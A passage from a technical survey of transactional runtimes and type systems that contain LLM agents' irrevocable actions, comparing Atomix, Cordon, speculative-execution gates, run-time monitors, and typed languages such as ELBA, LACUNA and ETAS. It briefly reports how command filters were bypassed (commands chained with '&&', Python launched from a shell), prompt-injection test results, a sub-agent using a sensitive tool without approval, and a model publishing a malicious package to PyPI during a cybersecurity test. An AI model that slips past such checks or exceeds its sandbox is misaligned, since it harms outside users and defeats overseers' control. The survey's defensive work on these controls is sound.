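Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests by changing orders in a simulated shop. They made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before taking effect, and others took effect but the agent never received the reply. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects.

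The Atomix paper compares Atomix with simplified versions of older mechanisms. In Try-Confirm-Cancel, every tool has separate functions to make, confirm and cancel a reservation. Another combines locks with a log that records each action in advance, so the runtime can roll it back. Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and repeats the work from there.

| Mechanism | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
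|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| sagas | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| locks and log | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| Atomix without frontiers | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| optimistic validation | 60% | 23% | 7% |
| no transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the highest fault rate, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16, which is a statistical tie. A larger run of 114 trials at the 10% fault rate was also a tie, at 59% for Atomix and 54% for checkpoint replay. The fault-free results come from only ten tasks, which is why Atomix could score higher with faults than without.

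A 30% fault rate is a stress test, far above what a normal service would produce. At that rate, a task with ten calls has a 0.7^10 ≈ 3% chance of avoiding every fault, so a mechanism that recovers badly fails almost every task.

Atomix's advantage also depends on the pattern of faults. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and agents with no transactions succeeded in 60%. The advantage was largest when calls took effect but their replies were lost. When this was the only fault, at a 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 30% for agents with no transactions.

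The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The frontier models in Li's experiments nearly always checked whether a call had succeeded before repeating it, so current agents might do better without a transactional runtime than the GPT-4.1 agents did.

### Emails from plans that failed

Atomix and checkpoint replay have similar recovery scores but differ on actions that nobody can undo. In a second experiment, an agent's plan included an email that became false when the plan later failed. The plan could fail for five reasons: a tool failed, the runtime discarded the branch, the agent's data was stale, a check blocked the commit, or a call timed out. The researchers tested each mechanism 100 times for each reason and counted the emails that were sent.

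| Mechanism | False emails in 500 trials | When they got out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel, set up for email | 0 | |
| locks and log, set up for email | 0 | |
| checkpoint replay | 200 | tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 300 | discarded branch, stale data, timeout |
| sagas | 400 | everything except a veto |
| no transactions | 500 | everything |

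Every mechanism delivered all 500 emails from plans that succeeded, so Atomix did not reach zero false emails by blocking valid ones. Sagas did badly because they send the email first and cannot compensate for it afterward. Checkpoint replay sent false emails when it repeated calls after a failure.

Two older mechanisms were as safe as Atomix, but only because programmers had written code specifically to hold back email. That code took about 50 lines per tool for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 30 for the locks and log, compared with about 17 for an Atomix adapter. Atomix therefore takes less work than these two, and programmers are less likely to forget a tool.

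Another test showed the effect of forgetting to protect a tool. An agent explored *K* alternatives in parallel and kept one, while Try-Confirm-Cancel protected only database rows. Each trial sent *K* − 1 false emails, one for each discarded branch, so 200 trials with 16 alternatives sent 3,000. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the locks and log also leak email unless someone configures them to cover it, but their results for this test show no such leaks.

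A last experiment combined faults, competing agents and irrevocable confirmations. At a fault rate of 10%, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 82% for optimistic validation, 81% for a lock on the whole workflow and 79% for Try-Confirm-Cancel. The four were again statistically tied. The lock made agents wait, optimistic validation rejected work, and Try-Confirm-Cancel needed more code for each tool.

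Mistakes in an adapter can be serious. The researchers introduced one kind of mistake at a time and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| listing too many resources | no errors, but less work in parallel |
| listing too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| putting a tool in the wrong class | 17 irrevocable actions leaked |
| leaving out a compensation | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |

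A programmer who is unsure should therefore list more resources. Declaring a tool irreversible is also the cautious choice if the agent does not need its result.

The prototype runs in a single process, and its protection against duplicates after a crash was tested only on a local database. The paper doesn't claim exactly-once delivery in general. If the runtime crashes just after the mail server accepts an email, it may send the email again after restarting, as the outbox relay may.

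### Cordon and the whole task

Atomix determines when an email may go out, but not whether its content is acceptable. In one test, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a rule about their meaning, and none of them after a check for that rule was added. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres its design on such a check.

In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note, and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each call looks normal by itself, but if the summary includes the key, sending the message reveals it to everyone in the channel.

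Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. Prepare: the agent's file changes go into shadow state, a private version of its files. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does. Shell commands run in a temporary copy of the files, normally without network access. Messages and other outward actions go into an effect outbox.
2. Validate: Cordon has recorded which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. It can therefore trace the Slack message back to the summary, and the summary back to the log with the key. It checks the complete task against its rules, including who may receive secrets and how many files the agent may delete.
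3. Commit or abort: Cordon either copies the changes into the real files and releases the messages, or discards both.

Shadow state works much like the log of an STM transaction, and TxOS similarly hid file changes inside the operating system. The effect outbox is the transactional outbox pattern with a check before release. Chen and colleagues also credit database recovery logs and sagas.

Before committing, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to change so that it can finish or undo the file changes after a crash. If a message may already have gone out, Cordon resends it only with evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and otherwise leaves the case for an audit. Most outbox relays instead risk sending a duplicate to avoid losing a message.

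The evaluation used 45 workflows that each led the agent into a harmful action, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files:

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| rules modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a cleanup command tried to delete many files in a folder the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox, which restricts where a program can act, would have permitted this. Cordon collected the deletions in shadow state, found more than its rules allowed, and discarded them.

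The result of 45 out of 45 has limited generality because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon's rules address, and wrote their own versions of the existing defences. The test is good evidence that checks on single calls miss harm that builds up over several steps, but it doesn't show how often Cordon would catch kinds of harm that no rule covers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent tasks, likewise lists Cordon's main conditions as its reliance on its validation rules and on approval for the effects it releases.

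Cordon did not make agents worse at harmless tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, they scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without, and on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, they scored 100% both ways. The risky workflows took 31 seconds on average when a person approved the flagged actions, compared with 26 seconds without Cordon. When the person rejected them, the average fell to 24 seconds because the agent stopped earlier.

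In 15 trials, Cordon rolled back file changes in about 4 milliseconds and left no differences from the original state. Resetting the files with Git typically left 73 differences, because Git's reset doesn't remove untracked files.

Cordon treats outward actions more strictly than Atomix does, keeping them all in the outbox until the whole task passes validation. An agent planning a trip with Cordon could not see a hotel's confirmation before the commit, whereas Atomix would make the refundable booking at once. Cordon suits tasks in which most of the work happens in files and the messages come at the end. Planarian, another runtime described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, takes snapshots of local files and records a compensation for every remote change.

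### Two held actions

Atomix and Cordon can both hold back two emails, but they can't release them as one indivisible step. Atomix sends them one after the other. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops retrying after a limited number of attempts and records which one was sent. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) explain in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that an indivisible release would require the tools themselves to offer a prepare step, as in two-phase commit.

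Trofimov and Novikov also compare what Atomix and Cordon try to prevent. Suppose one branch of an agent's plan reserves a meeting room and another sends invitations that name the room. The runtime keeps the branch with the invitations, discards the other and cancels the room. Each branch behaved correctly, but the guests have an invitation to a room that is no longer reserved. Atomix tracks such dependencies between branches, while Cordon covers one task at a time. As with any compensation, neither can undo what outsiders have already done in response to an action.

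### Calls that run on a guess

In the systems above, the runtime considers executing a call only after the model has decided to make it. Some newer runtimes start earlier to save time. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drafts the next call from the user's past calls, and the model verifies the draft, which takes less time than writing the whole call. Past calls are useful for this because they can be nearly identical to new ones, as when a user asks for Google's share price one day and Apple's the next.

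A runtime could save more time by executing the drafted tool call while the model is still verifying it. If the draft is wrong, the runtime discards the result, as an STM discards an attempt that fails validation. This is harmless if the call only looks up a share price, but if it transfers money to the person the user paid last time, the transfer has already happened by the time the model rejects the draft.

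SPECMEM therefore has a side-effect gate. Each tool's developer declares whether it is safe to run on a guess. Safe tools may run early, and all others wait until the model has confirmed the call. Song and colleagues deliberately don't use idempotence as the criterion, because deleting a file is idempotent but still does harm if it is the wrong file.

They compared the gate with two alternatives in simulated streams of 400 calls. The simulation had 14 tools with irrevocable effects, such as moving money, and 7 safe ones. The runtime drafted each call from the user's last call to the same tool, and the draft was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. Subtracting the safe calls from the published totals gives the middle column:

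| Policy | Wrong irrevocable calls executed | Correct irrevocable calls executed early | Safe calls executed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| run every draft | 124 | 41 | 214 |
| run irrevocable drafts only above a confidence threshold | 40 | 30 | 214 |
| run only tools declared safe | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The gate delays about 41 correct calls per stream, which still run but have to wait for the model. The confidence threshold delays only 11 correct calls but lets through 40 wrong ones, including some from the most harmful category.

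Confidence is unreliable here because the runtime measures it by how closely the new request resembles an old one, and very similar requests, such as "Send $50 to Ann" and "Send $50 to Dan", can have different consequences. On requests from a real benchmark, Song and colleagues found wrong drafts with a similarity as high as 0.9995 out of 1. A threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of the wrong drafts.

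The gate's count of zero follows from its design, because a runtime that never executes an irrevocable call on a guess can't execute a wrong one. The experiment therefore measures only the overhead of this safety. The figure of 124 isn't an estimate for real agents, since the researchers chose how often users would call dangerous tools. The zero also depends on correct declarations, because a tool wrongly declared safe would still run early. Song and colleagues also count actions with a compensation as safe, so a hotel booking with a $25 cancellation fee could run on a guess and cost the user $25 if the guess was wrong.

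This kind of gate predates agents. Song and colleagues cite work from 2005 on file systems that execute speculatively and buffer side effects until commit. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), which also relies on people to sort tools into safe and unsafe ones, takes the idea from processors. A processor may start an instruction before it is certain that the instruction is needed, but it buffers the instruction's writes until the instruction commits.

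Other designs differ slightly in which actions they let run early. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a cheap model runs ahead through any number of searches and lookups, and a stronger model reviews its progress before the first action that changes something. *AOSpec* (2026) also lets some actions with side effects run early, if they happen in a sandbox that can restore files and running programs. A file edit can therefore be safe to run early in one runtime and unsafe in another, but sending an email early is unsafe in both.

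### Transactions for data analysis

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) reinterpret the four ACID properties of database transactions (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) for agents and build a system that analyses data. In each short cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check succeeds, the cycle commits and the system adds its output to the workspace. If it fails, the system discards the output, removes the attempt from the model's input and tries again.

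On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. It took more than twice as many coding steps. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and in the model's input.

Sun and colleagues did not measure leaked effects, and their tasks gave agents little opportunity to cause them. An agent that only reads data and writes new files is close to an STM transaction, because its runtime can discard everything a failed attempt produced.

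## The argument for a ban in agents, premise by premise

An agent that only analyses data leaves its runtime little to undo, but many agents also book, pay and write to people. The case for giving them a rule like Haskell's rests on four premises:

1. Code that a system may rerun or abandon must contain no irrevocable action.
2. A runtime or model may rerun or abandon an agent's plan.
3. The runtime can recognise irrevocable calls before it executes them.
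4. Enough useful work remains without them.

If all four hold, irrevocable calls belong outside the part of the plan that the system may retry.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because the closest works each contain only part of it. Sun and colleagues draw their parallel with database transactions, not with STM. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) comes closest. Its agents write Haskell programs, and the compiler rejects a program of type `IO` where the developer has asked for a narrower type. The paper cites the 2005 paper by Harris and colleagues, but only as an example of types that prevent threads from interfering with each other, and it doesn't discuss reruns.

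### Repeated actions and mistaken ones

Idempotency keys seem to refute the first premise. If a payment service processes at most one payment per key, a plan that includes a payment can run five times without charging the customer more than once.

But a key prevents only the repeat launch, not the false launch. If the agent pays for a hotel and then finds that the meeting is in another city, the key ensures that the customer pays only once, but the room is still useless. Deletion has the same problem. The documentation for the agent-tool toolkit from Nuxt, a framework for building websites, labels a sample delete tool both idempotent and destructive. Repeating a deletion does no further harm, but the first one may have been a mistake.

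The premise is still too broad. Once an agent has bought a plane ticket, the harness should keep trying to send the confirmation email until it succeeds. Sending the email is irrevocable, but the harness can safely retry it because the decision behind it is final, provided that each attempt sends the same request and the mail service ignores duplicates.

An irrevocable action is therefore dangerous while the plan can still change. STM never needed to distinguish plans that can change from plans that are fixed, because a rerun always makes its decisions again. For agents, the premise should be that code must contain no irrevocable action while the system may still revise or abandon the decision to take it.

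### What an agent remembers of an abandoned attempt

Agents do repeat and abandon work, but not in the way an STM does. When a transaction aborts, the system discards its log, and the rerun starts with no record of the first attempt. An agent usually keeps the failed attempt in its context, the text that the model receives as input, so after finding one hotel full, it tries another.

The same memory could make a ban less necessary, since an agent that remembers sending an email may not send it again. But this protection is weak in practice, because agents in AppWorld repeated changes they had already made. Memory also doesn't help if the first email contained false information.

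The context can also mislead the agent after an abort. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sits between an unmodified agent and the outside world. The monitor can release an action, refuse it, or defer the decision and give the agent a stand-in result. If the monitor later refuses a deferred email, it can discard the email but cannot remove the stand-in result from the agent's context. It therefore has to notify the agent of the refusal. Otherwise the agent might write "customer informed" in the customer's file.

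A note like that can survive the run if the agent has a permanent memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and even fewer offered it for outside effects such as payments.

Deleting everything about the failed attempt would remove the false belief, but also the knowledge that the first hotel was full. Haskell's designers faced a small version of this choice and let an exception carry a value out of an aborted transaction so that the programmer could find the cause. An agent runtime can likewise remove stand-in results from the context and keep the reason for the failure.

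The second premise therefore holds, although abandoning an attempt undoes less for an agent than for a transaction. A ban keeps the abandoned attempt from affecting other people, but the runtime still has to correct the agent's information about it.

### Recognising an irrevocable call

A tool's name is often a poor guide to what a call will do. The extreme case is a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. `ls` lists files, `rm` deletes them, and another command could email them to a stranger.

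Some harnesses check the text of each command against a list of forbidden patterns. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways this fails. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it check only the first part of commands joined with `&&`, so a forbidden command could follow a harmless one. An agent can also start Python from the shell and use it to read or delete a file, an operation that a filter for shell commands doesn't recognise.

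Browser tools have a similar problem, because a click may open a menu or buy a ticket. Li adds that a click may only start a timer on the web page, so the tool can report success before the page has done anything that matters.

Whether a call can be reversed also depends on its arguments and timing. The hotel booking, for example, was free to cancel only until 6 p.m. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on risky tool calls, treats reversibility as a matter of degree rather than a simple yes or no. According to the paper, classical planning research calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state, and later research distinguished stronger and weaker forms of reversibility.

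A single label for each tool is not enough, because whether a call is safe to run early can depend on what the request contains. Song and colleagues give the example of a payment that is safe to run early only if the request includes an idempotency key, and they suggest a three-way decision for each call. Their example is doubtful, though, because the key would not help if the draft request named the wrong recipient.

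### What MCP's tool hints promise

The most widely shared labels are the hints in the Model Context Protocol. A post on the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four hints that describe a tool's behaviour:

| Hint | Default | Meaning if true | What a client may do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | the tool doesn't modify its environment | skip the confirmation | whether the request itself reveals a secret |
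| `destructiveHint` | true | the tool may destroy something, not only add | show a warning | whether anyone can undo an addition |
| `idempotentHint` | false | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | retry after a failure | whether the first call was right, and whether a late copy could overwrite newer work |
| `openWorldHint` | true | the tool deals with outside entities | treat the output with suspicion | whether the effect is permanent |

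None of these means "irrevocable". An email tool adds a message and destroys nothing, so its author could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. Nuxt uses that setting for a sample tool that creates a new record on every call. A harness that allowed every tool marked non-destructive inside a retryable plan might therefore allow email.

The hints can also be false. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The post recommends basing safety guarantees on deterministic controls, such as a sandbox or network restrictions. It classes a proposed label that is useful only when true as a contract, which the runtime or another layer should enforce.

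By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. But many servers provide no hints, and not every client applies these cautious defaults strictly.

### Listing the safe calls instead

Haskell allows a short list of operations inside a transaction and bans everything else, including harmless actions such as reading the clock, so it doesn't need to recognise which actions are irrevocable. An agent runtime can follow the same policy. It needs to recognise only some of the calls that it can safely discard or undo, and it treats every other call as irrevocable, including any use of an unrestricted shell.

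Programmers can lengthen the list by building tools differently. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents that share data. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the command that deleted it, so each of the system's tools has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a copy of the database. The second performs the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. The system discards the saved copy once the agent's session commits.

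This doesn't work for external mail and payments. CoAgent's programmers label tools that perform these actions unrecoverable when registering them, and the system does not run them until all agents ahead of the caller have committed.

A shell can also be on the list if it runs on a temporary copy of the files without network access, as in Cordon. The same `rm` command is then safe because the sandbox limits its effects, and no program has to interpret the command's text.

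Someone still has to draw up the list correctly. In Atomix, misclassifying a tool was enough to let irrevocable actions through. A cautious list makes such mistakes less likely, but it also excludes more of the useful calls, so the argument then depends more on the fourth premise.

### When acting is the task

The purpose of many tasks is an irrevocable action. A user who asks an agent to refund a customer wants the refund issued, so an agent that only proposes one hasn't completed the task.

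A ban like Haskell's only postpones the irrevocable action. An agent handling a refund request can look up the order, check the refund policy and draft the message inside the retryable part, then issue the refund outside it. The ban becomes a problem when the agent needs the real result of one irrevocable action before it can plan the next.

*Kairos* sorts outward actions by this criterion. The monitor can apply a file change to a private copy. It can also hold back a message whose reply only reports success, and let the agent continue with a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the content of the reply, the monitor must judge the request before sending it.

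How much this matters depends on where such requests fall in the plan. If only the last step of a twelve-step plan is irrevocable, the runtime can discard up to eleven steps when something fails. If steps 4, 8 and 12 are all irrevocable and the agent needs the replies to the first two, the runtime can never discard more than three. A support agent that has to ask a customer a series of questions would gain little from a ban, while an agent that spends an hour on research and then sends one report would gain a lot.

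Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that strict rules can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. They gave agents tasks in a simulated Slack workspace where some messages contained an attacker's instructions, and forced the agents that read these messages to obey them. Across four models and 2,940 runs, agents without rules resisted 70% of the attacks and completed 73% of the tasks. Agents with rules about where information could flow resisted every attack but completed only 44% of the tasks. These rules differ from a ban on irrevocable actions, so a ban could reduce task completion by more or less than this. Cordon held back outward actions without lowering agents' scores, but the tasks suited this approach.

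A ban can also reduce the work of approving an agent's actions. If the retryable part contains no irrevocable calls, people need to approve only the calls outside it. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes. Asking them to approve a short list of final actions would interrupt them less often than asking about every shell command.

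The fourth premise is therefore true of only some jobs. It can support a ban on irrevocable actions in the stretches between actions whose real results the agent needs, but not throughout the agent's work.

### A sketch with two types

Haskell can check its ban before a program runs because `STM` and `IO` are different types. An agent language could make a similar distinction. Let `Plan a` be the type of work that the runtime may discard and retry, and `Act a` the type of work that may include irrevocable actions:

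```haskell
searchFlights :: Trip -> Plan [Flight]
holdRoom      :: Trip -> Plan Room
replan        :: Plan a

settle        :: Plan a -> Act a

buyTicket     :: Flight -> Act Outcome
cancelRoom    :: Room -> Act ()
emailClient   :: Ticket -> Act ()
askPerson     :: Flight -> Room -> Act ()
```

The only function from `Plan` to `Act` is `settle`, which corresponds to Haskell's `atomically`. It runs a plan until an attempt succeeds, makes that attempt final and returns its result. Calling `replan` discards the current attempt, cancels any reservations it made and asks the model for a new plan. No function converts an `Act` back into a `Plan`.

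A business trip would then look like this:

```haskell
bookVisit :: Trip -> Act ()
bookVisit trip = do
  (room, flight) <- settle (do
    room    <- holdRoom trip
    flights <- searchFlights trip
    case flights of
      []         -> replan
      flight : _ -> return (room, flight))
  outcome <- buyTicket flight
  case outcome of
    Bought ticket -> emailClient ticket
    SoldOut       -> cancelRoom room
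    Unknown       -> askPerson flight room
```

Suppose the trip is meant for Tuesday:

1. The first attempt holds a room for Tuesday and finds no flight, so it calls `replan`. The runtime cancels the room. The client has heard nothing.
2. The model writes a new plan for Wednesday, which holds a room and finds a flight. `settle` makes this attempt final and returns the room and the flight.
3. `buyTicket` asks the airline for the ticket. If the purchase succeeds, the email to the client can give the arrival time on the real ticket.
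4. If the flight has just sold out, the program cancels the room. If the airline's reply gets lost, the program asks a person to find out what happened, although an idempotency key would be better if the airline accepted one.

If the model moved `buyTicket` into the plan, the compiler would reject the program for using an `Act` where a `Plan` is required. The model would get an error message, and no ticket would be bought.

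The types don't help much after `settle`. The runtime no longer cancels the room automatically, so whoever writes the `Act` part must remember to cancel it. The types also don't stop a loop in that part from buying two tickets, just as Haskell's types don't stop a loop from sending ten emails. The harness should therefore define the `Act` part in advance and let the model rewrite only the plan.

The sketch also hides a second bridge. Holding a room contacts a hotel, so the tool's programmer must have turned an `Act` into a `Plan`, perhaps with a function like this:

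```haskell
undoable :: Act a -> (a -> Act ()) -> Plan a
```

`undoable` takes an action and its compensation. For example, `holdRoom` could combine a reservation with `cancelRoom`. But the compiler would also accept an email combined with a compensation that does nothing. `undoable` is therefore as dangerous as Haskell's `unsafeIOToSTM`, and the library must prevent the model from using it.

Existing designs classify actions differently. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small formal language for agents, the tool-calling agent writes programs of a single type, `IO t`, which doesn't separate retryable work from final actions. *λ_A* (2026), another formal language, proposes as future work to label every tool call `io`, which would put a flight search in the same class as a ticket purchase. *MemTX* (2026) divides tools into reversible and irreversible ones, and an agent must commit its plan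 before it uses an irreversible one. For example, the system blocks a refund until the agent has committed or withdrawn its belief that the customer is eligible. It checks this at run time, so a mistake shows up only when the agent attempts the call.

### Haskell programs written by a model

Zhou and colleagues have built most of what the sketch would need. Their system, ELBA, has a function called `agent`, which sends a prompt to a model and gets back a Haskell program. The developer chooses the type the program must have. ELBA runs the program only if the compiler accepts it at that type, and otherwise returns the error to the model for another try.

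One of their examples is a public calculator whose programs must have the type `Int`. A malicious user might ask it to delete all the files on the server and then work out a factorial. The model might write such a program, but deleting files is an `IO` action, so the program would have the wrong type and would never run.

A useful agent needs some effects, so developers can define types that allow only certain ones. A program of type `BibIO` can search a database of computer science papers, fetch an entry and append it to a bibliography, but it can't write anything else to a file. If the program calls another agent, that agent must also produce a `BibIO` program or something more restricted, so a parent can't give its sub-agent more freedom than it has itself.

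A developer could define `Plan` the same way and ask the model for a program of type `Plan (Room, Flight)`. ELBA would then reject a plan that bought a ticket. `BibIO` itself doesn't make a program safe to retry, because the program can append an entry and then fail, and nothing removes the entry.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if a language enforces a property for every program it accepts, the property also holds for the whole agent system. The result holds only if all the surrounding code, including the retry logic, is in the same language. The developer must also define the types correctly, and the model must use only the part of Haskell that excludes "unsafe" functions.

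### LACUNA and the half-finished snippet

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to Scala, a language in which ordinary code can freely change variables and perform input and output. A program contains a gap marked with the type of value it needs. When execution reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks all of that code before any of it runs.

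In their example, a variable `balance` holds 100, and the program asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes:

```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces text instead of a number. LACUNA rejects the snippet, and `balance` is still 100. A system that checked the result only after running the code would already have lowered the balance to 50. A corrected retry would then lower it to 0.

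This resembles an abort that leaves no trace, but it covers only rejected snippets. Suppose a snippet emails Ann and then reads a file that doesn't exist. The types are correct, so the snippet runs, and the email has already gone out when the read fails.

A rejection can also leave work half-finished if a snippet contains another gap. The outer snippet passes its check and starts to run, but when it reaches the inner gap, the model may fail to produce acceptable code within the allowed tries. Anything the outer snippet did before that point remains, even though the inner one changed nothing.

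LACUNA can also limit which actions a snippet may take. With a further Scala feature switched on, code can use the network or a file only if it has access to a particular value, called a capability. A developer can choose which capabilities to provide in each phase, so a planning phase without the mail capability could not send email. This gives much the same ban as a separate `Plan` type.

The guarantees depend on the Scala compiler, the runtime and the surrounding program. They also require a "safe mode" that blocks two ways around the types, including starting an outside program. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler doesn't check whether the snippet does what the user wanted.

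In tests with planted malicious instructions, attackers reached their goal in 8 of 1,898 trials. An attacker can still succeed by getting the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

Both models completed fewer tasks with LACUNA than with ordinary tool calls. On 392 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper's abstract describes this as on par, but the difference is 14 percentage points. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. That model had trouble writing valid Scala, and in one group of tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its snippets. The gap would probably be smaller with a stronger model.

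### ETAS and the order of requests

A type such as `Plan` determines which actions a piece of code may take, but not in what order. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, designed a language for agents that checks both. Their main example requires an agent to ask for approval before it changes a code repository. With an email instead, the program might look like this:

```
spec ApprovedSend = Approval.request >> Mail.send;

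flow notify(m: Message) -> unit
  ![Approval.request, Mail.send] ~ ApprovedSend {
  if perform Approval.request(m) {
    perform Mail.send(m);
  }
}
```

The list after the exclamation mark is an effect row. It names every operation that `notify` may pass on to the outside world, and the compiler rejects the code if the function could pass on any other. The `spec` line requires every `Mail.send` to come after an `Approval.request`.

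To check the rule, the compiler works out which sequences of requests the code can make. Write *g* for an approval request and *w* for sending. `notify` first makes request *g* and then either stops or makes request *w*, so its possible sequences are *g* and *gw*. The rule permits the empty sequence and any sequence that starts with *g*. If *A* stands for the sequences the code can make and *P* for those the rule permits, the code passes when

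Pref(*A*) ⊆ *P*,

where Pref(*A*) also includes every unfinished beginning of a sequence in *A*. There are three possible results:

- If every sequence is permitted, the code needs no further check of the order.
- If every complete sequence breaks the rule, the compiler rejects the code.
- If some sequences are permitted and others aren't, the compiler adds a monitor, which checks each request at run time and stops the program at the first forbidden one.

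The compiler follows calls from one agent to another. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Goose, an open-source agent, in which a main agent needed approval for sensitive tools but a sub-agent ran one without asking. In ETAS, the main agent's rule also covers the sub-agent's requests.

The rule also permits *gww*, one approval followed by two emails, so it doesn't prevent a retry from sending a duplicate. It requires only that the program asked for approval first. The `if` in the code checks whether the answer was yes, and the host, the program that carries out the operations, separately checks permissions.

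### Dry runs that still count

ETAS lets a developer intercept an operation with a handler. A dry-run handler for `Mail.send` lets the program continue as if it had sent the email. The operation then disappears from the effect row, because it no longer reaches the outside world.

In an ordinary language with effect types, the request would also disappear from the compiler's records. A plan that emailed people without approval would then pass every check during the dry run and break the rule only when somebody removed the handler. ETAS keeps intercepted requests in a separate summary and applies the ordering rule to that summary, so the unapproved email causes an error even in the dry run.

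A ban on irrevocable actions in retryable plans would need to use the effect row instead of the summary. If a handler queues an email until commit, the plan is safe to discard before then because nobody has received the email. A ban based on the summary would forbid every request for an email, so it would reject this plan too. The summary is better suited to rules such as requiring approval, which should apply whether the email is real, queued or simulated.

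Tan and colleagues prove that a program in a small core version of the language never performs an outside operation missing from its effect row and never makes a request that breaks its rule. The proofs assume that every outside action goes through the host and that the host's operations have no unreported effects. If an operation called "read file" also sends usage data to a server, the compiler won't detect this.

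One cited incident shows what can happen when a boundary is missing. In a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 was told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and the package affected outside users. A type that described the network as simulated could not have prevented this.

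A run-time monitor also can't undo the calls made before the one it blocks, so a plan could buy a ticket and then halt at an unapproved email. *Soteria* (2026), which checks a plan formally and then guards its execution, tries to keep the agent going after a block. In one example, a model skips a required check while cancelling a flight. The guard blocks the call and lists the permitted ones, and the model corrects itself. But if a permitted call returns an error, Soteria lets the model try again, although the first attempt may already have taken effect and checking the order of steps can't determine whether it did.

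The tests of ETAS's safety rules were small. The compiler accepted two correct sample programs and rejected four with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing approval. Part of a coding agent written in ETAS also behaved as expected in all ten scenarios, with scripted replies in place of a live model. The tests show that the checks work on simple cases, but they don't measure how much effort describing the hundreds of tools a large agent might use would take.
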